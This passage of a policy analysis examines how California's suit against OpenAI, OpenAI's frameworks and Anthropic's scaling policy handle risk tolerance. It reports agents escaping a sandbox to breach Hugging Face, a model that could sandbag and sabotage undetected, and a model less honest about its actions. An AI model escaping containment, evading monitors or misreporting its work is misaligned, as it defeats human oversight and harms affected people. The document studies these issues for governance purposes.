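On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. Both are much older than SB 53, which the caption does not cite. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could in principle use it to raise a breach of another statute.

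In the introduction, the state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but does not identify those policies there. The state does not challenge the wording on acceptable risk in OpenAI's framework in either the caption or this allegation.

The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were strictly controlled and constantly overseen. According to the complaint, the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. A judge can decide whether those assurances were misleading without deciding how much risk a developer may run.

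The nuisance claim comes closer to that question. California courts generally ask whether an interference with the public's rights is both substantial and unreasonable, and they weigh the harm against the social value of the conduct. Bonta hasn't offered a figure for this either. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the danger "this already unacceptable risk". Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) reports that he gave his standard at a press conference as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". The complaint's test is whether safeguards were enough to "adequately protect the public". That is very close to the "adequate protection" that American nuclear law requires. The nuclear regulator later chose numbers to help it judge safety, but SB 53 gives no agency that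 task for AI.

The complaint contains one number that looks like a frequency. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Turning this count into a rate would require the number of tests OpenAI ran. Eighty failures in 1,000 runs would be 8%, and eighty in 10 million would be 0.0008%. The count also doesn't show how many of the incidents could have led to serious harm.

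SB 53 might not have required developers to report these incidents. Under the act, loss of control is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape that hurts nobody is reportable only if it fits another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The reported harm from the Hugging Face attack was far below the act's thresholds for catastrophe, since the platform said that the agents accessed five customer datasets.

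The older laws also carry different penalties. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, so 400 violations by one defendant would equal a single maximum penalty under SB 53. But the state is also seeking the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations and court orders to change how OpenAI operates.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That reply may help OpenAI under a test of reasonableness, since courts consider common industry practice, although they don't treat it as a complete defence. It would not help against a numeric limit such as 1 in 10,000, because a company that exceeded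 the limit would be in breach no matter how many of its rivals did too.

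## OpenAI: severe harm in figures, "sufficiently minimize" in words

SB 53 holds large developers to the commitments in their own frameworks, and OpenAI has two frameworks. It published the Preparedness Framework for its own purposes in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. It published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet SB 53 and the EU code. In both, OpenAI gives a figure for severity but no numeric limit on likelihood.

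### The Preparedness Framework of April 2025

In a footnote, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability under this framework: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria. Two of these, "plausible" and "measurable", don't involve probability, although they sound as if they do. "Plausible" only means that OpenAI can identify a causal pathway to severe harm, and "measurable" means that it can test for the capability.

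Each category has two capability thresholds. A model at the High level can "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and OpenAI promises not to release it without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical level presents "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector", and needs safeguards even during development. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools they had in 2021. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the full engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention.

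OpenAI's wording comes close to a likelihood limit when it describes the risk at the High biological level as "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks, but it gives neither the present frequency nor the size of the increase. If such attacks now happened once in 50 years, an increase to either once in 40 years or once in 5 years could be called significant, although the second would add 36 times as many attacks per year as the first.

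### When a risk is "sufficiently" minimised

For each plausible route to severe harm, OpenAI's staff choose safeguards, a way to measure each one, and a performance target for it, called an "efficacy threshold". The framework has no values for these thresholds. Staff then compile a report on the safeguards, including an assessment of the residual risk.

An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". It considers the model's capabilities, how harm could occur, the evidence on the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

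As part of this judgement, OpenAI promises to evaluate how likely severe harm is once its safeguards are in place, but the panel has no set likelihood at which it should refuse. "Minimize" alone would mean reducing the risk as far as possible. "Sufficiently" lets the company stop earlier, and the framework doesn't define where. British nuclear operators may also stop before the risk reaches zero, but unlike OpenAI, they have an upper bound on the risk and a test of whether the next precaution is worth its cost.

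OpenAI claimed in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the revision introduced "stronger requirements" for what sufficient minimisation means in practice. The blog ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible but objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't address "level of assurance", so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The appendix on safeguards supports this objection. It suggests many kinds of evidence, such as the results of public jailbreak competitions and the time staff take to fix a known jailbreak, but sets no pass mark for any of them. For a model that might act against its developers' intentions, one possible argument is that it has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming.

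The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision and is responsible for "accepting any residual risks". The same person appoints the panel's members and can decide without the panel's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but the directors would have no better benchmark for judging it than the executive had.

OpenAI has also reserved the right to require weaker safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It would first have to confirm this rigorously, publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk". The standard therefore depends partly on how much risk already exists. If a rival had raised the annual chance of a large attack from 1% to 3%, OpenAI could argue that a further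 0.1 percentage points was not meaningful. A fixed limit of 2% on the total would rule out any addition, because the total would already be above it.

### One-fifth of the time

The most precise figure in the framework is for AI self-improvement, the ability of a model to speed up AI research. A model is Critical if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and can sustain this pace for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3 completed in four weeks, which implies that it took about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

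This capability threshold is a ratio of two speeds. A model would reach it by cutting the time to four weeks and sustaining that pace, but not by cutting it only to five weeks. OpenAI is concerned that its oversight might then fail to keep up with new risks, including losing control of the system. The threshold doesn't include an estimate of how likely that is. To set a likelihood limit, OpenAI would have to add a second number, for example by requiring that the chance of losing control of a model at this pace stay below 1 in 10,000 a year.

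If a model reaches the threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI would decide what that standard is. It also calls this half of the threshold a "lagging indicator", so several months of very fast progress might pass before anyone could confirm that the model had reached it.

In September 2026 OpenAI added a condition in words, writing that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

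### The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced its second framework on 28 May and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new document is OpenAI's published framework under SB 53. For the EU, it is only the public summary of a fuller framework, so the AI Office may have seen details that the public has not.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower severity threshold. It adopts California's phrase "foreseeable and material" and includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. If "thousands" of deaths in the older framework means at least 2,000, and "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, the new threshold is 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for financial damage. An attack that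 killed 300 people would count under the new framework but not under the older one.

The second and third capability tiers for biological weapons and cyberattacks repeat the older High and Critical definitions almost word for word. This is some evidence that OpenAI didn't use the method Koessler and colleagues recommend, which starts from a maximum probability and works back to the ability that would exceed it. Attacks that kill 50 people are presumably easier to carry out than attacks that kill thousands, so under that method a much lower severity threshold would normally have produced lower tiers. OpenAI may have decided that the same tiers suit both thresholds, but it doesn't explain why.

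OpenAI states that it estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for cyberattacks, for loss of control, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The framework contains no such estimates and no probability scale, not even a verbal one from "unlikely" to "likely". OpenAI then explains that, where appropriate and practicable, it estimates risks using tiers that describe what a model might be able to do. The framework gives no conversion between these tiers and probabilities.

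The tiers contain no test scores either. The published table defines the cyber tiers in words, such as automating attacks "against reasonably hardened targets", although OpenAI describes them as a system that "seeks to quantify model capabilities" and "incorporates risk estimates". The tiers for loss of control are mostly "exploratory". OpenAI has no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the EU code requires capability tiers for that risk too. OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand.

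In the section on accepting risk, where a numeric limit would naturally appear, OpenAI writes that it considers "the scale and probability of harm", reviews the tiers and adds safety margins. Its one example of a margin is that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. This precaution allows for uncertainty about what a model can do, not about how often people will be harmed.

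If the residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI will not release the model unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". Each phrase is defined by the other, so together they don't set a limit on risk. The risk tiers don't set one either, because OpenAI doesn't designate any of them as too dangerous to release. Three months later, it released a model that met the description of the highest cyber tier.

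### Why OpenAI considered Astra acceptable

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities. The company was still testing the model but could not "rule out the critical capability level at this time", according to its statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

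On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating, its first for any model. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same post, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", and it released the model two days later.

It offered three main kinds of evidence:

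- Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In tests that tempted a model to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did.
- Classifiers and monitoring systems would catch some of the misuse or unauthorised actions that the model's own training failed to prevent.

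At a refusal rate of 91.5%, about 85 out of 1,000 similar requests would get past Astra's own refusals, a large improvement over 410 for Sol. But OpenAI did not announce a minimum rate beforehand, so the result doesn't show that Astra met a target. Like any safeguard's success rate, it also doesn't measure the chance of a catastrophe.

The weight the second result deserves depends on the number of tests. As a rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). If it never happens in a hundred tests, the rate could still be about 3%, and after a thousand, about 0.3%. OpenAI also cautioned that these tests ran without its cyber safeguards and do not reflect normal use.

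Most of this evidence compares Astra with Sol. Such comparisons can show that a model behaves better than the last one, but not that the remaining risk is low, particularly when the new model is also more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, but was harder to monitor. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

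The amount of undetected misbehaviour depends on both findings. If a new model misbehaved half as often as the old one, but monitors missed three times as large a share of that misbehaviour, the undetected amount would rise by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). Nothing OpenAI published shows that this happened with Astra. The company judged its overall protections good enough, but did not state what result would have changed that judgment.

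In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level. When it announced that Astra had reached that level, the framework link in *Path to Astra* still led to the April 2025 version. The post did describe, without giving numbers, what safeguards for a Critical cyber model must achieve. They must "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model for serious attacks, and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. That may satisfy the requirement to specify a Critical standard before development continues.

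### Safety cases and a cancelled release

Later in September, OpenAI published guidelines on making a safety case for the training of a new model, in which it acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted whether such safety cases would be enough, but thought full implementation would be "miles ahead" of current practice.

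The top-level claim of a safety case can be numeric, such as that the chance of a model escaping during training is below 1 in 100,000, or qualitative, such as that the risk of escape is acceptable. A safety case with a qualitative claim can still make a company set out its evidence and assumptions, but the conclusion is hard to dispute, like any other claim that a risk is acceptable.

David Robinson, who formerly led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, argued that AI companies lack the redundancy and rigour of nuclear power plants, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. He called for layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning.

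OpenAI has shown that it can stop a release without a numeric likelihood limit. At the end of September it dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained in a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by thezvi that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users honestly what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. This is good evidence that the company's safety tests affect its decisions. But OpenAI again compared the model with its predecessor, whose own risk it had never expressed as a probability. Such comparisons can keep risk from rising, but they don't establish that it was low to begin with.

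### Layers of protection and the 35-second stop

*Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how OpenAI handles a model in three stages: research, use by its own employees, and release to customers. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, including sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), monitoring, and training the model to behave as intended. At each stage, it evaluates "whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access".

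Whether a set of layers is sufficient depends heavily on whether they fail independently. If four layers each fail one time in ten and the failures are unrelated, all four will fail together one time in 10,000. If a single cause defeats all of them, they will fail together one time in ten. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents got out of their sandbox, and OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed the lack of monitoring to the company having underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Such a misjudgement could weaken several layers at once.

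OpenAI has published several precise figures about these protections. They come from the November post; an August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026); and reports by the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and the Indian magazine BusinessToday, in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

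| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | The longest a research workload should keep producing output after somebody orders it to stop |
| 30 minutes | The target for issuing an alert once monitoring has picked up worrying activity |
| 30 minutes | The time staff have to show that a top-priority alert is false before they are expected to pause the activity |
| 15 minutes, then 3 | The time OpenAI took to flag a training model's escape to the internet on 20 September, and then for a person to start reviewing the alert |
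| About 20% | The computing power that monitoring needs, relative to the computing power it watches |

These are all operational figures. The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and in the September incident, 18 minutes passed before anyone began to read the alert. That delay would be too long for an agent that needed only a minute to copy a password, but it can be short enough for a slower attack. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack with its new monitoring, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to BusinessToday.

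These figures are relevant to risk because stopping an incident faster reduces its harm, but they don't limit how many incidents occur. OpenAI could meet the 35-second limit every time whether it had one escape a year or a thousand.

### The announced rewrite, and a proposed cap on capabilities

In the August post, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to revise the document. It aimed to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and to reflect the abilities of future models and the settings they work in. It did not mention risk tolerance among the planned changes.

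No new version of the Preparedness Framework was publicly known by 4 December 2026. The April 2025 version, together with the Frontier Governance Framework, was still the latest known statement of how much risk OpenAI accepts. The company had committed to reviewing the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but a review need not lead to a new edition.

OpenAI has proposed a different kind of numeric limit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards that cap how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, the Greek site InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed a set level. The industry could raise the caps as confidence in safety techniques grew.

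The main yardstick would be perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. For a text of *N* words or word fragments, to which the model assigned the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations. More capable models score lower, so a limit on capability would be set as a minimum perplexity. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities of words, not the probability of harm. Two models with the same perplexity could pose very different risks if one had internet access and weak safeguards and the other ran in a sealed environment.

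The measure also has technical weaknesses. According to InfoCom, Pachocki conceded that laboratories cannot easily compare their scores and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the caps.

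## Anthropic: from "acceptable levels" to published risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first policy of its kind from any company, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep risk "below acceptable levels". It then dropped that promise and began publishing regular reports that rate its risks with phrases such as "very low" and "low". Anthropic has changed its policy often, but the policy has never included a numeric likelihood limit.

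### "Below acceptable levels"

Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". The wording is the same in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), effective 31 March, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective 14 May.

Anthropic relied on capability thresholds. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon had to meet the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard, a set of safeguards that Anthropic described as "intended to mitigate risk" to acceptable levels. In practice, a model's risk counted as acceptable once the model met the standard, and Anthropic didn't specify the acceptable level separately. It had weighed risks against benefits when it designed the standards, but it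 didn't express the result as a probability.

The ASL-3 standard itself was qualitative. Anthropic had to show through adversarial testing that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that it set no pass mark because the right one would depend on how good its monitoring was and how quickly it could respond to a jailbreak. This is a reasonable objection to counting jailbreaks, because ten jailbreaks that each work for an hour give attackers ten hours of access, while one that works for 30 days gives them 720. But Anthropic could have limited the hours of access instead.

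Another requirement came closer to a limit. Anthropic had to specify beforehand what evidence would show that a system was "operating within the accepted risk range", but the policy gave no upper or lower bound for that range.

These versions imposed serious consequences even without a numeric limit. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not provide them or an adequate interim substitute, the company had to withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights (the learned parameters). It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until security met the ASL-3 standard.

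### Numbers that Anthropic tried and dropped

The first version of the policy required Anthropic to run its tests early enough to leave a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal forecasts, because the science of evaluations was not "mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) also acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and wrote that "quantitative predictions may become necessary".

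This is the closest Anthropic has come in its policy to explaining why it sets no numeric limit. But the explanation is about the margin on a capability test, and a company could be unsure of that margin and still decide the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept. Anthropic hasn't expressly rejected a numeric risk tolerance in any version of the policy.

### Why version 3.0 dropped the promise

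In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic explains that its earlier promise applied to the absolute risk from its own models, whatever other developers did. It now argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. In its view, if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the company that paused loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

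The argument can be correct in principle. Suppose a careful developer adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a catastrophe and its rivals together add 2 points. If the rivals would add 2.3 points without the developer's safety research, a pause would remove 0.1 points and add 0.3, leaving the world worse off. But this only explains why a company might knowingly exceed a limit on its own risk, not why it couldn't state how much risk it was adding. The argument also works only if somebody has at least a rough idea of these quantities.

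In a post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons:

- **Ambiguous test results.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. The tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.
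- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- **Cost and feasibility.** One company might be unable to meet the highest safeguard levels alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the strictest of its security standards for model weights "currently not possible".

Only the first of these reasons concerns whether Anthropic could estimate a probability. It is a good reason to distrust a single precise figure, but a company can express that uncertainty as a range, such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 a year, and decide in advance what to do if the range extends above its limit. The other two reasons concern whether Anthropic could accept the consequences of keeping a strict promise.

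### What replaced it

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and several concern likelihood. For example, a developer should make "a strong argument" that small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing its models. For sabotage by AI systems, the test is whether the systems could cause "substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic does not estimate the current odds or give a figure for "significantly" or "substantially", and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

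Anthropic promises a risk report on its own models every three to six months. In each report, it must assess the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

Under the old rule, there was supposed to be a level that risk must not exceed. Weighing risks against benefits, like Judge Hand's formula, sets no such level. If Anthropic thought one model's benefits justified a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, it could think a model it believed to be ten times as valuable justified a 1 in 1,000 chance.

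A firm commitment to delay remains, but it depends partly on competitors, so whether it applies to a model can change even if the model's risk does not. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model (one that could dramatically accelerate AI research) and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it must delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

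GovAI thought honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It considered the risk reports valuable for transparency, but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

On the updates page, Anthropic describes the risk reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The policy itself calls for an analysis of "remaining absolute risk" but doesn't require the analysis to be quantitative.

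### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest known version, includes a record of what changed after February:

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated research; confirms that Anthropic may pause even where the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
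| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated research again; requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a public report |

The May revision lowered the severity threshold for an attack with a new kind of weapon. In version 3.0 the damage had to be "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19, but now it has to be "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19. Anthropic doesn't give a number of deaths for this threshold or for catastrophic risk in general, which it illustrates with "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It handles the figures in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

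The threshold for automated research does contain numbers but, like OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement, it doesn't limit the chance of a catastrophe. It is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times a year, and at double speed it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

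### Sabotage: "very low but not negligible"

Anthropic's first report of this kind was a practice run in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. In February 2026 Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, concluding that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". The wording doesn't make clear whether dropping "fully" meant that the risk had gone up. Neither conclusion includes a probability or a time period.

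Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which accompanied version 3.0 of the policy, makes several claims in its case on sabotage. The first is about what to expect of a model before testing it, based on experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and the difficulty researchers have had in producing coherently or subtly misaligned models. The second is that testing before release found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, only limited misbehaviour in particular contexts. In the separate Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic also covers how it monitors its coding tool and protects model weights.

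Estimating the probability of each step turns an argument of this form into a calculation. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous goal, a 5% chance that such a model evades monitoring, and a 10% chance that the resulting sabotage leads to a catastrophe. The combined probability is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 1 in 10,000. If each estimate were three times too low, the true probability would be 27 times as high, or about 1 in 370. Many people would call both probabilities "very low", so the label could stay the same even when the errors are large enough that they should change a decision.

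Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, appeared on 7 April. Three days later the company narrowed one piece of its evidence about monitoring, clarifying that its adversarial testing had covered "one key component of the monitoring system rather than the full system". With a calculation like the one above, readers could have checked how much this changed the estimated chance of evading monitoring, and therefore the result.

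METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

As with OpenAI's tests of Astra, a clean record provides little evidence about how likely rare events are. If a model caused a major incident once a year on average, there would be about an 89% chance of seeing none in the first six weeks. METR's agreement is also hard to interpret, because METR used Anthropic's phrase without attaching a figure to it.

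### Automated research: a verdict that METR rejected

METR was much more critical of the February risk report's section on automated research and development. Anthropic argued in that section that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) published its review in May, after seeing some non-public material, and wrote: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It had significant concerns about the rigour of the overall argument and about how Anthropic had interpreted survey results on the use of its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reached the same conclusion.

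METR objected to how the verdict was supported, but the verdict could still be correct. Under the policy, reviewers are supposed to comment on the overall level of risk as well as the reasoning, so a reviewer could publish its own probability, although reviewers aren't asked to.

Anthropic's next risk report, on 14 August, rated this risk "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the cybersecurity blog rud.is. The higher rating is consistent with METR's criticism, but the timing doesn't show that METR caused it. Anthropic was less confident than before because its models had saturated its best task-based tests. Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, evaluators can no longer use that test to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, and they have to rely more on judgement when rating the risk.

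According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged, and that this had made its AI research significantly faster, although not yet twice as fast. This evidence helps show how far Anthropic was from its capability threshold, but not how likely a catastrophe was.

Even careful readers have trouble keeping track of these ratings. rud.is reported that the rating for automated research "stays at" low, but it had probably gone up. METR, which had examined that section in detail, described the February verdict as "very low".

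### Biological weapons: filters that weren't running

Anthropic could no longer use quick tests to argue that its models lacked dangerous biological knowledge, so its case depended heavily on safeguards. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, filters that block help with biological weapons. In August, Anthropic disclosed that these filters had not covered some conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* put the number of these conversations at 133 million and considered this the most serious disclosure in Anthropic's report.

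rud.is described the result as a "quiet retroactive downgrade" of Anthropic's safety rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, though the risk still wasn't rated above "low". The February report had therefore assessed this threat while one of the main protections had a gap that the company didn't know about.

The number of conversations doesn't show how much the risk rose. About 13 dangerous requests went unfiltered if the rate was one in 10 million conversations, and about 1,330 if it was one in 100,000. Contractors may also be less likely than the general public to attempt an attack. Anthropic would need estimates of these rates to tell whether the gap had pushed the risk above a numeric limit, and its policy had no such limit.

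The disclosure also shows that the new reports can be useful without numbers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that he had expected mistakes at least as bad but hadn't expected Anthropic to reveal them all. He had been sceptical of the reports at first but changed his mind.

### How large is the step from "very low" to "low"?

The August report also raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the threat that includes sabotage, from "very low" to "low". Although the headline verdict was still a single word, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Anthropic's argument on this threat as more formal than its arguments on the other two, automated research and weapons.

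Anthropic uses the same vocabulary in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In July 2026, it rated alignment risk "very low" in the card for Claude Opus 5. In September, it rated misalignment risk "low" in the card for Opus 5.5, which appears to indicate a higher risk than the earlier rating.

The August report makes that reading less certain. It covered the company's models as of 15 July, before the release of Opus 5, and already rated their risk "low". So Anthropic gave an older group of models a worse rating than it had just given to a newer one. There are at least three possible explanations:

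- The August rating covered many models together, including an unreleased one called Model 2, while the July rating covered only Opus 5.
- Anthropic became more cautious between July and August about what it calls "very low", and applied the new standard to Opus 5.5.
- Opus 5.5 really was riskier than Opus 5.

More than one of these explanations may apply, and the two words don't show how much each contributed. Some of the evidence had clearly changed since February. Anthropic's policy treats misalignment as more dangerous when a company relies heavily on its AI systems and gives them access to sensitive assets, and by August Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. That would increase the opportunities for sabotage even if the models' behaviour had stayed the same.

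The labels don't show how much the risk increased. Suppose the boundary between "very low" and "low" were 1 in 1,000 a year. An increase of about a fifth, from 0.9 to 1.1 in 1,000, would change the label, but a ninetyfold increase, from 1 to 90 in 100,000, would not. The policy doesn't define either term or specify the boundary between them.

The move from "very low" to "low" didn't trigger any new duty under version 3.4 either, because no clause depends on the difference between them. For both ratings, Anthropic has to explain why it believes the benefits justify the risk, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. It must publish a further analysis if it considers the risk from the whole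 industry "high" and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risk other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

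## The nearest approaches: NVIDIA, Cohere, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind

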